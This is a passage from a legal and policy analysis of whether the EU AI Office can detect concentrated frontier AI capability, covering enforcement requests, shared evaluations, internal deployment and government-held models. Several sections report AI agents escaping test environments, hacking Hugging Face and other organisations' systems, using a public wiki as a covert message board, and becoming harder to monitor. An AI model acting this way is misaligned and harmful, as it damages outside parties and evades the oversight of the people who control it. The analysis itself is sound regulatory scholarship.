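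The AI Office can easily defend comparing information from several providers if the comparison helps officials assess systemic risk. Passing that information to the Commission's competition department is harder to defend, even though it would stay within the Commission. The Office would have obtained the information for a stated purpose under the AI Act, and reviewing a merger is a different purpose.

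In the competition case *Dow Benelux* (1989), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could not use information from one investigation for another purpose, but could open a new inquiry because of what it had learned. If the courts took the same approach to the AI Act, the Office could not give a developer's cloud contract to merger officials as evidence. It could perhaps tell them that the relationship deserved attention, and they could then demand the contract under their own powers. Such a tip would be enough for detection, but whether Article 78 allows one is untested.

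Formal proceedings create a different risk for rivals. If the Commission relied on company B's test results in a case against company A, A's named outside lawyers and technical experts could normally see B's documents without redactions. These lawyers and experts could not show the documents to A, and could use them only for the proceedings and related cases. Under the implementing regulation, anyone who voluntarily gives the Commission documents for such proceedings agrees that they may be disclosed in this way, so a cautious company might prefer to wait for a formal request.

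Publishing only an index could still reveal trade secrets, because there are so few developers at the frontier. Suppose that three developers share a market and the Office publishes an HHI of 3,800. A developer that knows its own share is 50% can work out that the other two shares add up to 50 and their squares add up to 1,300, so they must be 30% and 20%.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission sent its first requests under Article 91 in the last week of August 2026. Mätzler dates them to 24 August, and Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said in an interview published by Euractiv on 26 August that the Commission had used its new powers that week. *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) is consistent with this, since it gives 1 September as the date on which the Commission confirmed the requests.

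One strand of the requests concerned the safety and security of the most advanced models. Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, what access they gave outside evaluators, how they dealt with outside safety recommendations and how they monitored use after release. The other strand concerned copyright and transparency, and was aimed at companies that had not published a summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions.

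Accounts differ on how many companies received each kind of request. Euractiv reports that more than 30 companies received questions about copyright, while Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, gives more than 30 as the total for the first requests. Euractiv's account seems more reliable because Euractiv spoke to Virkkunen directly. The number of companies that received the security questions is unconfirmed.

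It is also unconfirmed whether OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, and Cornelißen writes that the Commission would not say. Virkkunen explained that some providers had received none because the Commission was already in close dialogue with them. According to Cornelißen, the requests went mainly to companies without such contacts. The Commission may well have left out both OpenAI and Anthropic in August.

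dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported on 9 October that the Commission had formally demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems carried out cyberattacks. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, adds that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office considered them insufficient. In December, a spokesperson confirmed that the Commission was assessing replies from both companies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

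The October questions followed several incidents in which AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, broke out of tests. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organisations. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that Google disclosed a similar incident in September, in which a Gemini model accessed three companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. Whether Google received similar questions is unconfirmed.

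OpenAI also filed an incident report about agents that had used a wiki in the Austrian city of Graz as a message board. The company publicly confirmed the episode on 5 September. Two days later, the Commission confirmed that it had the report, but a spokesperson would not say when it had arrived. Providers must report serious incidents without undue delay, yet Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's managers had known about the episode for weeks. If OpenAI did report late, the Office's other sources of information it hasn't requested may be just as slow.

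On 11 September the same spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, warned that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of the scientific panel about loss of control, whether people can still monitor advanced models, and AI that improves AI. In November, Uuk reported that the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their practices. It had also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

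Formal proceedings against both companies could begin in December 2026 or be delayed until January, according to a Bloomberg report that Stanciuc describes. The Commission says it has so far only sent them requests for information. It has not announced a fine or an evaluation under Article 92 for any provider. A case might fail if the Act does not cover models that escape from a test environment, a legal question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

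None of the reported questions concerns owners, customers or total computing power. The Office has understandably focused on incidents, so it learns most about developers whose models have caused trouble. A developer that quietly built a year's lead without any of its models escaping would have given officials no comparable reason to question it.

### The same tests for every provider

The strongest argument that the AI Act could detect concentration is that the Office could run the same tests on every provider's best systemic-risk model. This would measure the gap between the leader and the followers directly. The Office would no longer have to compare companies' own tiers, forecasts and scores, which they produce by different methods and on different dates.

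For example, officials could prepare 400 secret tasks that involve finding flaws in software. They would give every model the same tools, time and computing budget, remove the safeguards and run all the tests in the same week. If A's model solved 70% of the tasks and B's solved 62%, the gap would be eight points. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is

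√(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 400 + 0.62 × 0.38 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.033, or 3.3 points.

The 95% range is about twice that on either side, so A's true lead would probably lie between 1.5 and 14.5 points. With only 100 tasks, the range would be 13 points on either side, too wide to show with confidence that A led. Because both models attempt the same tasks, comparing their results task by task would usually be more precise.

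Officials could then convert the gap into time. If the best models had been gaining two points a month on these tasks, an eight-point gap would be a lead of about four months. If a year later the lead on the same test had grown to nine months, that would be clear evidence that this capability was becoming more concentrated.

Researchers outside government already compare public models on shared benchmarks, and anyone with a modest budget can test one. This weakens the argument that only a regulator can detect a lead in capability.

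However, a general benchmark score could hide concentration in one dangerous skill. A developer might be close behind the leader in general ability but much further behind in something governments care about, such as carrying out cyberattacks.

The Office could add to outsiders' tests by testing models without safeguards, using questions that developers have never seen, and requiring reluctant companies to take part. These advantages are greatest for dangerous capabilities, where public versions of models are most likely to refuse to answer and outsiders have the least reliable data.

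The EU may already have begun in a small way. Cornelißen reports that by 10 September ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It is not publicly known whether ENISA gives both models the same tasks. The European AI Office has also organised a workshop on "embedded evaluations" of systemic-risk models.

Uniform tests can also mislead because scores depend on how well the testers use a model, and a setup that suits A's model may lower B's score. The Office could let each provider adapt the setup, and record the scores with and without those changes. If A led by eight points under the common setup but by only one when each company used its own, officials should not conclude that A was four months ahead.

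### Staff

Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people in July. Agence Europe reported that Virkkunen told the European Parliament in June that the AI safety unit had more than 40. The two counts may have different dates or cover different staff. Whether the Code's chairs recommended 100 staff for this work is unconfirmed. Christoph cites a report by the organisation Pour Demain that called for at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models.

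Regular comparisons would require roughly 11 full-time staff if the Office tested ten providers' best models twice a year and each evaluation occupied four people for six weeks. The 20 evaluations would take 20 × 4 × 6 = 480 person-weeks a year, and the estimate assumes 44 working weeks per person. Eleven staff would be 30% of a unit of 36 but only 11% of a unit of 100.

The smaller unit could manage this, especially with outside experts, but its staff also have to read Model Reports, follow up incidents and prepare possible cases against two of the world's leading developers. Christoph pointed out in May that the Omnibus, then still a proposal, would also make the Office responsible for many AI systems that companies build on their own models. Routine comparisons have no deadline, so managers will be tempted to postpone them when an incident occurs. Testing only the five strongest models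 once a year would need fewer than three full-time staff, but the Office might then discover a new leader almost a year late.

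## Models that companies keep for their own use

If the AI Office ran the same tests on every provider's best systemic-risk model, it would measure the gap between models on the EU market. But a developer's strongest model may be one that only its own staff use, and lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers such models.

### Why the strongest model may not be on sale

Keeping a model for a company's own use is usually called internal deployment. *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a memorandum from the AI safety laboratory Apollo Research, defines it as making a model or system available only within the company that developed it.

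Staff often use a model for months before customers do. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it, according to the legal commentary *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025; current version May 2026). Anthropic's staff used versions of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 before their release, and OpenAI's staff apparently did the same with GPT-5.5.

Other models stay inside the company or reach only a few outsiders. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes an OpenAI report from the summer of 2026 that mentions an "internal-only research model". *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (Huxiu, 2026), a Chinese legal commentary, reports that OpenAI never intended to release this model and that Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview.

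A company may keep a model to itself because its safety tests are unfinished, because criminals could misuse it, because it costs too much to run for millions of customers, or because it is worth more as a tool than as a product. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They think the gap between internal and public models may grow as models gain capabilities that help attackers as well as defenders, and as developers use AI to speed up their own research.

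Apollo Research considers autonomous AI research one of the most consequential uses of internal models. Pistillo cites OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal, announced in October 2025, of having an automated "research intern" running on hundreds of thousands of chips by September 2026. Customers would never see most of the intern's work.

Release dates can therefore hide a lead. Suppose A and B release equally capable models on the same day in June, but A finished its model the previous December and B finished in May. Public tests would show no gap, although A was five months ahead and has had that time to build a better model.

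Faster research can then widen the lead. If A's internal model speeds up its research by 50% and B's by only 10%, A completes 18 months' worth of work in a year and B completes 13.2. A's lead grows by 4.8 months' worth of work, and outsiders may not notice until A releases the results.

### The argument that the Act leaves these models out

Chapter V imposes duties on providers, and a company becomes a model's provider only by placing the model on the EU market. The rule is broader for AI systems, the finished products that companies build on models. A company can also become a system's provider by putting the system into service in the EU for its own use.

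Article 3(63)'s definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market. Read literally, this means that an unreleased model used for these activities is not legally a general-purpose AI model, however capable it is.

Two further exclusions apply to the whole Act. Article 2(6) exempts models developed and put into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A university's model for studying how language models learn would be a clear example. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development activity on a model before it goes on the market.

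Under recital 97, the duties for models should not apply when a company uses its own model for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. *Are you a GPAI model provider*, a guide by the law firm Weil, concludes that models for internal use are generally out of scope if they meet both conditions.

Huxiu criticises the legislators for writing the rules with finished models in mind. Developers usually train an existing frontier model further instead of starting from scratch, and a model still in development can already do much of what a finished model can, including cause harm.

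### The argument that the Act covers them

The exclusions are limited. A general-purpose model that writes research code and also drafts contracts for the company's lawyers fails the "sole purpose" test in Article 2(6). Recital 25 also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, and improving a commercial chatbot looks much more like product-oriented research. Article 2(8) exempts product-oriented research before release, but not testing in real-world conditions.

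The law firm Freshfields notes that the Commission's examples of placing a model on the market include some uses for internal processes. Weil explains that a company becomes a provider if its internal model fails either condition in recital 97. For instance, a model that decided which customers to ban from a chatbot would affect people's rights, even if customers never used that model.

It is harder to decide whether a model that helps train its successor is "essential" to a service. If the developer could not have built the successor without it, the successor's customers depend on it indirectly. But the same is true of the developer's office computers and electricity supply, and a court might limit "essential" to things a company needs to run the service day by day.

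Recital 97 is an even stronger argument for coverage. After describing the exemption for internal processes, it states that models with systemic risk should "always be subject to the relevant obligations" because of the harm they could do. Read naturally, this means the exemption doesn't cover the most capable models. However, recitals help courts interpret the articles and cannot create duties that the articles lack. A company could also reply that no obligations are "relevant" to a model it hasn't placed on the market.

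Pistillo also examines the rules for AI systems, which can apply when a company puts a system into service, when it uses the system from within the EU or when people in the EU use the output. Under recital 97, a developer's model counts as placed on the market once the developer builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. An internal coding assistant is an AI system, so if engineers in a Dublin office use it, the model inside it might count as placed on the EU market. The developer could avoid this by restricting the assistant to staff outside the EU.

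A provider may have to notify the Commission of a model before training begins. The Commission considers that the duties apply throughout a model's lifecycle, which begins with its large pre-training run and continues through all later development, deployment and use (Arnold & Porter, *Generally Speaking*, 2025). The Code of Practice lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, and requires providers to describe in their Model Reports how they use a model to develop others.

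These rules make a good case for supervising a model before its release if the developer plans to release it. They are weaker evidence about a model that will never go on sale, because they apply to providers, and the dispute is whether the developer is that model's provider. The Code is also voluntary and cannot extend the Act's scope.

Pistillo calls it "an open question" whether the AI Act covers internal deployment, and argues that Articles 2(1), 2(6) and 2(8) complement each other when each is given its most plausible reading. Kwon and Casper (2026) reviewed the EU rules, two American state laws and a federal bill, and found that ambiguities in their scope could let internal systems escape regulation. Andrš warns companies not to assume that "what stays in-house stays out of scope".

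### Three cases

Under the narrow reading, the duties to assess risks and report incidents begin only when a model goes on the EU market. Under the broad reading, they also cover the developer's own use of a systemic-risk model.

The first example is a model that the developer later releases in the EU. In early February 2027 the developer decides to train the model and sell it in Europe, and in mid-February it notifies the Commission. If it has signed the Code, the AI Office receives its Safety and Security Framework about five weeks later. Training ends in June, staff use the model from July, and customers get it in January 2028. The Model Report is due only on release, so the Office would learn the model's planned compute 11 months before it received the full test results. The broad reading wouldn't change the report's due date, but the developer would have to report any serious incident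 during internal use.

This timetable assumes that the developer planned the release from the start. If it didn't decide whether to release the model until December 2027, it could argue that it had nothing to notify until then. The notification would arrive a few weeks before the release, after staff had used the model for half a year. Officials can't easily tell whether a company is undecided or is delaying its notification.

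In another case, a developer uses a model only to write code and train its successor. Under the narrow reading, the Office would receive nothing directly about this model. If the model wrote private training text for the successor, the successor's documentation should mention it, but the Office normally has to request that documentation. If the model only wrote code and ran experiments, it might not appear in the documentation at all, even though this is the model that matters most for a growing lead.

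Under the broad reading, the developer would notify the Commission before training and have to assess the model's risks. The Model Report would still have no obvious deadline, because the Code ties it to placing the model on the market. The Office would have to ask for test results or evaluate the model itself.

The Act is weakest when a developer offers a model only to selected customers outside the EU. The exemptions for research and internal use don't cover this commercial use, but the developer doesn't need them because it hasn't placed the model on the EU market. Weil advises American providers that want to stay outside the Act to prohibit use in the EU in their contracts. Ten American banks could then have a better model than any European competitor, and the developer would have no duty to tell the Office.

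That could change if a customer brought the model into Europe. If the developer had clearly excluded the EU and a customer still built the model into a product for sale there, the Commission's guidelines would treat the customer as the model's provider. Officials would then question a company that might know very little about how the model was trained.

| Case | What the Office learns under the narrow reading | What it learns under the broad reading |
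|---|---|---|
| Released in the EU later | Planned compute before training; a signatory's Framework about five weeks after notification; full test results around release | The same, plus serious incidents during internal use |
| Used only to write code and train its successor | Possibly a mention in the successor's documentation, on request | Planned compute before training; serious incidents; test results if it asks |
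| Offered only to selected customers outside the EU | Nothing, unless someone brings the model into the EU | Usually the same |

### What the Office knew about the Hugging Face incident

An incident in July 2026 made this academic legal dispute a practical one. Hugging Face disclosed a breach of its systems on 16 July, and five days later OpenAI revealed that two of its own models had caused it during an internal test. They were GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship, and a more powerful model that OpenAI had not released.

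*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch and Bastians, 2026) reports that OpenAI also informed the AI Office. Euractiv described this as a notification under the AI Act. It is unconfirmed when OpenAI did so, and whether the Office knew about the unreleased model before the incident. For 12 days after OpenAI's public statement, the Office could not compel the company to answer questions, because its enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

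OpenAI stated in its technical report of 26 August that the internal-only model had "the broadest confirmed role in the incident". Huxiu adds that outside investigators found OpenAI's staff had noticed unusual communication between models in May and June and let training continue. If so, the company had warning signs weeks before Hugging Face's disclosure.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act required a report of the incident. The duty to report serious incidents comes from Article 55(1)(c), according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Constantin reports that some lawyers think the research exemption places testing outside the Office's authority. Herbosch and Bastians think this incident had to be reported but warn that future ones may not have to be. Huxiu suggests the Commission could itself classify the internal model as posing systemic risk, but is unsure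 whether the duties would then cover tests before release.

GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement supports the case for a duty to report. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the EU market, OpenAI was its provider, whatever the legal status of the other model. This argument would not apply to an incident that involved only an unreleased model.

The exception for real-world testing in Article 2(8) may not cover OpenAI's test, even though the test left the laboratory when it reached another company's computers. The Act defines testing in real-world conditions as testing an AI system for its intended purpose in order to gather data. That suggests a planned trial, and nobody at OpenAI planned a trial outside the laboratory.

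The Commission has asked providers about internal testing. Constantin reports that its first requests asked whether providers run their models in environments the models cannot escape. No court has yet ruled on whether providers must answer such questions about unreleased models, and companies may prefer to answer rather than go to court. Reporting an incident also carries little legal risk for them, since the Commission has said that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

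The Office sometimes hears of incidents without a formal report. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September that officials knew about another OpenAI incident, called "RubyGems", and were in contact with the company. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed an official report. Euractiv noted that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a provider has to report it.

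The most useful fact to emerge for detecting concentration was that OpenAI had a model more capable than any available to the public. It would have been just as useful to officials before the accident. An incident report also doesn't have to include facts that would show the size of the lead, such as how long staff had used the model or how much it sped up their research.

### How California treats internal use

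California's frontier AI law, SB 53, avoids much of this dispute because it applies to a developer once it starts training a frontier model, whether or not it plans to sell the model. As Pistillo notes, large developers must assess and manage catastrophic risk from the "internal use" of their frontier models. They must explain how they do this in a public framework and send the state's emergency services office summaries of any assessments of this risk, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose.

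A developer that used a model only to train its successor would therefore have duties under California's SB 53, although the EU might never learn of the model. But SB 53 covers fewer models, since its threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that the company had used less than 10^26 operations to train most of the Claude models it released that year. An internal model trained with 8 × 10^25 operations would be well above the EU's threshold but outside California's rules on internal use.

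The Californian summaries also cover only catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than a billion dollars in damage. A developer could truthfully report that its internal model posed no such risk without mentioning that the model had put the company a year ahead of everyone else.

SB 53's incident-reporting rules are weaker still. Arnold and Llerena explain that three of its four types of reportable incident require actual harm, such as injury or death. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. They conclude that the law arguably did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face incident. The EU did receive a report, although its law may not cover internal models.

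The Office can read the public frameworks, but it has no right to see the summaries. Article 78(5) of the AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries under confidentiality agreements. Arnold and Llerena would like the EU and the United States to share more information about incidents, but they point out that some state laws restrict what states may share from companies' assessments of internal use.

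### Asking about every large training run

The AI Office could learn more about internal models without a change in the law. To check that providers notify every model above 10^25 FLOP, it could ask each provider to list all its training runs above that threshold in the past year, with the compute used and, for each model it did not notify, the reason.

Suppose a company has notified the Commission of two models, the larger trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP, but lists three other training runs, one of which used 9 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials would learn that the company's largest model was an internal one, trained with three times the compute of the larger notified model. They could then ask what the internal model was for and whether it met the conditions in recital 97.

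A company might object that models it will never sell are outside the Office's authority. The Office could reply that it can't check this claim without knowing which models the company means. This seems reasonable, because the request is closely tied to a duty in the Act and the answer would fit on a page. The argument would not work against a developer with no model on the EU market, because the Commission can request this information only from providers.

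## Models held or directed by governments

A government can hold a frontier model without being a provider that the AI Office may question. It can also leave the model with a private company and decide who can use it. The Act deliberately excludes some of these arrangements because they serve military or national security purposes. Others fall outside the Office's powers only because nobody offers the model on the EU market.

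### What "exclusively" excludes

Paragraph 3 of the EU AI Act's *Article 2* contains the two main parts of the exclusion. Under the first, the Act does not affect member states' powers over national security. The second exempts AI systems that companies or authorities market, deploy or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". Both apply to private companies that do such work as well as to public bodies.

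The exclusion therefore depends on the purpose, not on the product or its owner. The EU AI Act's *Recital 24* explains what happens when purposes are mixed or change. Suppose a company sells software that picks out vehicles in drone footage:

- If only armies buy it, the Act doesn't apply.
- If police forces buy it too, the company must comply with the Act, although the armies' own use stays outside it.
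- If the company developed it for road authorities and an army adapts it, the army's use is outside the Act and the civilian sales are inside.
- If an army lends its military version to a rescue service, the Act applies to the rescue work, and the rescue service should make sure that the software complies.

The recital leaves out the word "exclusively", but it brings systems with mixed purposes into the Act, so the result is the same.

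### Whether the exclusion covers models

The military exemption in the second part of Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act mentions only AI systems. Article 2(1) names AI systems and general-purpose AI models separately, and the research exemptions in Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention both. A court could conclude that the legislators named models whenever they wanted to exempt them. Chapter V would then apply to a model on the EU market even if every product built on it were military.

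On that reading, an army's targeting system would be exempt from the Act, but the Commission could demand the source code of the model inside it. The first part of Article 2(3) could avoid this odd result, because it protects member states' powers over national security from the whole Act, including Chapter V. A model built for the Polish intelligence service would therefore probably be outside the Act on either reading.

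The first part does not protect foreign governments. A company that sells a model in Europe could not use it to avoid the Act just because the Pentagon is also a customer. It is unsettled how a court would treat the second part.

### Governments as providers

Article 2(4) exempts non-EU authorities and international organisations only when they use AI systems under agreements on police and judicial cooperation with the EU or its member states, and only if they offer adequate safeguards for fundamental rights. An American police force that uses face recognition to help Dutch prosecutors might qualify. Article 2(4) does not mention national security or general-purpose models.

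A government that offers a model to Europeans can have the same duties as a company, because the definition of a provider includes public authorities. If a foreign state laboratory trained a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and sold access to it in the EU, it would have to notify the Commission. If it gave the model away, it could argue that it was not acting in the course of business and so had not placed the model on the market. The threat of a fine would also be weak, because an authority with no turnover would face a maximum of €15 million, and the Commission would have to collect it from a foreign state.

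### Three ways for a state to hold a model

If a defence ministry buys a commercial model, the Office still receives the provider's usual notification and reports. The sale is harder to detect because these documents don't have to name customers. A Model Report must describe the versions in use and how their safeguards differ, so it should mention a version that answers the ministry's questions about weapons when the public version refuses. If the ministry uses the public version, the report doesn't have to mention that use, even if the ministry has reserved half of the developer's computing capacity.

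A version made specially for an intelligence agency is harder to assess. If the developer adapts its commercial model, the Commission counts the two as one model because they share a training run. The Office would then know the compute and general abilities of the common base, but could badly underestimate the agency's version. Suppose the developer used 4 × 10^25 FLOP to train the commercial model and another 4 × 10^23 to train the agency's version on classified material about breaking into networks. The total would rise by only 1%, too little to change a compute figure rounded to two significant digits, although the agency might have the best model in the world for that task.

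If the developer instead trained a separate model for the agency, the Office would probably receive nothing. Article 2(3) would protect a member state's agency, and a model supplied only to an American agency would not be on the EU market. In *The AI Act National Security Exception*, Vogiatzoglou (2024) doubts that many companies will develop separate products to avoid the Act, because serving only security agencies may not be profitable. The agencies may also lack the money and skills to develop such systems without industry. This argument is convincing for models trained from scratch, which are very expensive for a single customer, but less so for adapted versions, which can be cheap.

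The Office would learn nothing directly about a model that a state trains in its own laboratory and never markets, because there is no provider to notify the Commission, answer questions or hand over the model for testing. Officials could still read research papers and chip import statistics, and members of the scientific panel could pass on what they had heard. But the Office's own figures might show four companies with similar capabilities when a state laboratory was a year ahead of them all.

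### Influence and redactions under the Code

Signatories of the European Commission's Code use the Framework to describe how governments influence their decisions, and the Model Report to state whether such influence affected a particular model. Under Measure 7.7, they may redact a Model Report only where a national security law that binds them requires it. Measure 1.4 requires them to give the Office unredacted access to the Framework, with no exception for national security law.

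The exception applies only when a law requires the redaction, so a government official's request or a confidentiality clause in a contract is not enough. The law need not be European, so US law could qualify, and many of the leading signatories are American.

The Office might therefore learn from a Framework that a developer gives a US agency a month with each new model, but not from the Model Report that the agency had one of those models held back. The second fact is more useful for detecting state concentration. A developer worried about breaking secrecy law could also describe the procedure in its Framework so generally that officials learned little.

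Redactions can themselves be informative. If company A's Model Reports have blacked-out passages under the heading on outside influence and company B's have none, officials know which company to ask about its dealings with governments. However, Measure 7.7 doesn't require signatories to mark or explain what they remove.

Incident reports have a stricter rule. Measure 9.2 permits redactions only where other EU law requires them, so American secrecy law does not justify leaving out details. An American company is unlikely to break its own country's law to follow a voluntary European code.

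The Code also lists "proxy evaluations for classified materials" among its examples of test methods. In these, testers replace a secret task with a similar one that they can discuss openly. A developer could use such a test to show the Office roughly how capable a model is without revealing what its government knows.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The Brennan Center (2026), an American law and policy institute, called the order a "chaotic" ban on foreigners using Fable 5, the public version of Mythos 5.

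The government's motive is disputed. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* suggested that officials were less worried about the model than angry with Anthropic, which had tried to limit military uses of Claude. The official explanation was risk, and Fortune (2026) quoted a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had worked with the government to address the models' dangers.

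That letter allowed Anthropic to restore some access to Mythos 5 in late June, but only for selected American organisations. There were more than 100 of them, according to Fatimah (2026) in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*. Both models returned on 1 July, although Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

The public would have noticed the withdrawal in any case, because a model that anyone could use was no longer available. Anthropic itself announced the partial return. The AI Office did not yet have its enforcement powers.

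Even with those powers, the Office would have learned little from routine reports. A signatory must update a Model Report if its case for the model's safety weakens, and taking a model off the market does not weaken that case. However, the Office could have asked Anthropic what risks the US government had identified. It would have had a sound legal basis for asking if the model was on sale in Europe, because the Act requires the company to assess the same risks.

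The order showed that a government can suddenly concentrate access to a model. For a few days, the US government let American organisations use Mythos 5 while Europeans could not, although neither the model nor its developer had changed.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 is a better example of how such an intervention could keep information from the Office. At the US government's request, OpenAI initially limited the model to a small group of companies, which *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) identified as American. A Model Report is due only when a model goes on the EU market, so a foreign government that delays the European release also delays the report. The Office may have only a compute figure for a model that never reaches Europe. If the model is eventually released there, the report should state that government input affected the decision to release it.

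### The unpublished American framework

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. According to Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, the order told the national security agencies to develop a classified benchmark of models' cyber capabilities and to design a framework under which developers could voluntarily ask whether an unreleased model qualified. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) puts government access at up to 30 days before release.

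The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but according to the Lawfare article, a licensing system exists in practice. In June, Axios' *AI+ Government* had already described a "shadow AI policy" of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* described the order as part of a wider preference for executive discretion over ordinary rules.

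The public learned of the framework from the order but has not seen its terms. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration reportedly completed the text in early August and declined to publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about it.

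The Code may reveal more here than in any of the other cases. Signatories must keep their Frameworks up to date, so if the American process influences their releases, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should each have explained how. Officials could compare the three accounts to reconstruct part of a policy that the American public cannot read. But a developer could say that the tests are voluntary and that it makes its own decisions, and so have little to describe. There is no confirmation of what the companies have told the Office about the process.

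If US agencies run the classified benchmark on every leading model before release, they will have comparable evidence of whose models are most capable of cyberattacks. The US government could then measure this form of concentration while the EU still relied on each company's own tests. The AI Office would gain similar evidence by testing all providers' models in the same way.

### The NSA and cryptography

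On 2 December 2026, three US government bodies warned that discoveries by American AI companies affected some cryptography in current use, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). One was the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. The next day, The New York Times reported, citing unnamed sources, that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. The NSA had made the request weeks earlier, according to Faisal's *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (2026).

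Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI issued a joint statement on 5 December. The companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models, promptly told the US government, and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". The statement mentions no request to pause. On 8 December, Barrett (2026) wrote in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA had disputed reports that it made such a request.

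VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, describes a much broader role for the agency. According to the article, Google had reported similar progress, the administration had asked the companies to pause, and the matter had stayed secret for months. The article also claims that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows and occasionally slows them, "like a secret regulatory regime". VandeHei names no sources for these claims, so they are weaker evidence than the joint statement. But the statement alone establishes that the US government knew about the weaknesses before the public did.

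Europeans learned of them from the American announcements and from news reports such as The Brussels Times' *Leading AI companies identify weaknesses in internet safety* (2026). The joint statement mentions no EU body, and it is unconfirmed whether the AI Office knew earlier.

The Act gave the companies no clear duty to tell the AI Office. No Model Report was due because the models were unreleased, and finding a flaw without exploiting it is hard to class as a serious incident. Once such a model goes on sale in the EU, a signatory must report the test results relevant to cyberattacks, but American secrecy law might require it to redact the most important ones. The Office could have asked every provider what its released models can do against common forms of encryption, but before December it had no public reason to ask about encryption in particular.

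There was a good argument for secrecy, since each additional person who knew of the weaknesses made a leak more likely. But secrecy also meant that only a few companies and one government knew where some of the internet's protection was weak, while other governments relied on that protection.

### ENISA's access to Mythos 5

Anthropic announced in April 2026 that Mythos could outperform humans at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. European officials wanted to test it. Before the AI Act's enforcement powers took effect, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told reporters that the Commission would use them to get access "if needed", according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

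Anthropic then offered access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and the two discussed how ENISA would keep the model secure, according to Agence Europe. The public learned of this case from the Commission, when Regnier confirmed on 10 September that ENISA was testing Mythos 5. ENISA got access three months after selected partners did, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* noted that this access did not include the newer Mythos 5.1.

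The new powers may have helped ENISA gain access, since it did so within six weeks of their start. But Anthropic had made its offer before the powers began. In The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), Regnier describes the access as "granted" after "constructive engagement", which sounds more like negotiation than a legal demand.

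The Commission might have been able to insist on testing Mythos 5. Article 92 lets it test models on the EU market, and Mythos 5 was available only to approved partners. But Fable 5 is the public version of Mythos 5. If both come from the same training run, they count as one model under the Commission's guidelines, and the Commission could have argued that offering Fable 5 in the EU allowed it to test Mythos 5 too. Cornelißen adds that the Commission would not say which model versions are available in the EU.

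The delay also matters for detection. An American agency that receives a model 30 days before release has it about four months earlier than a European agency that receives it three months after release. In that time the developer may release a better version, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.1, and the European agency's measurement of the developer's lead would then be out of date.

### The treaty argument and its limits

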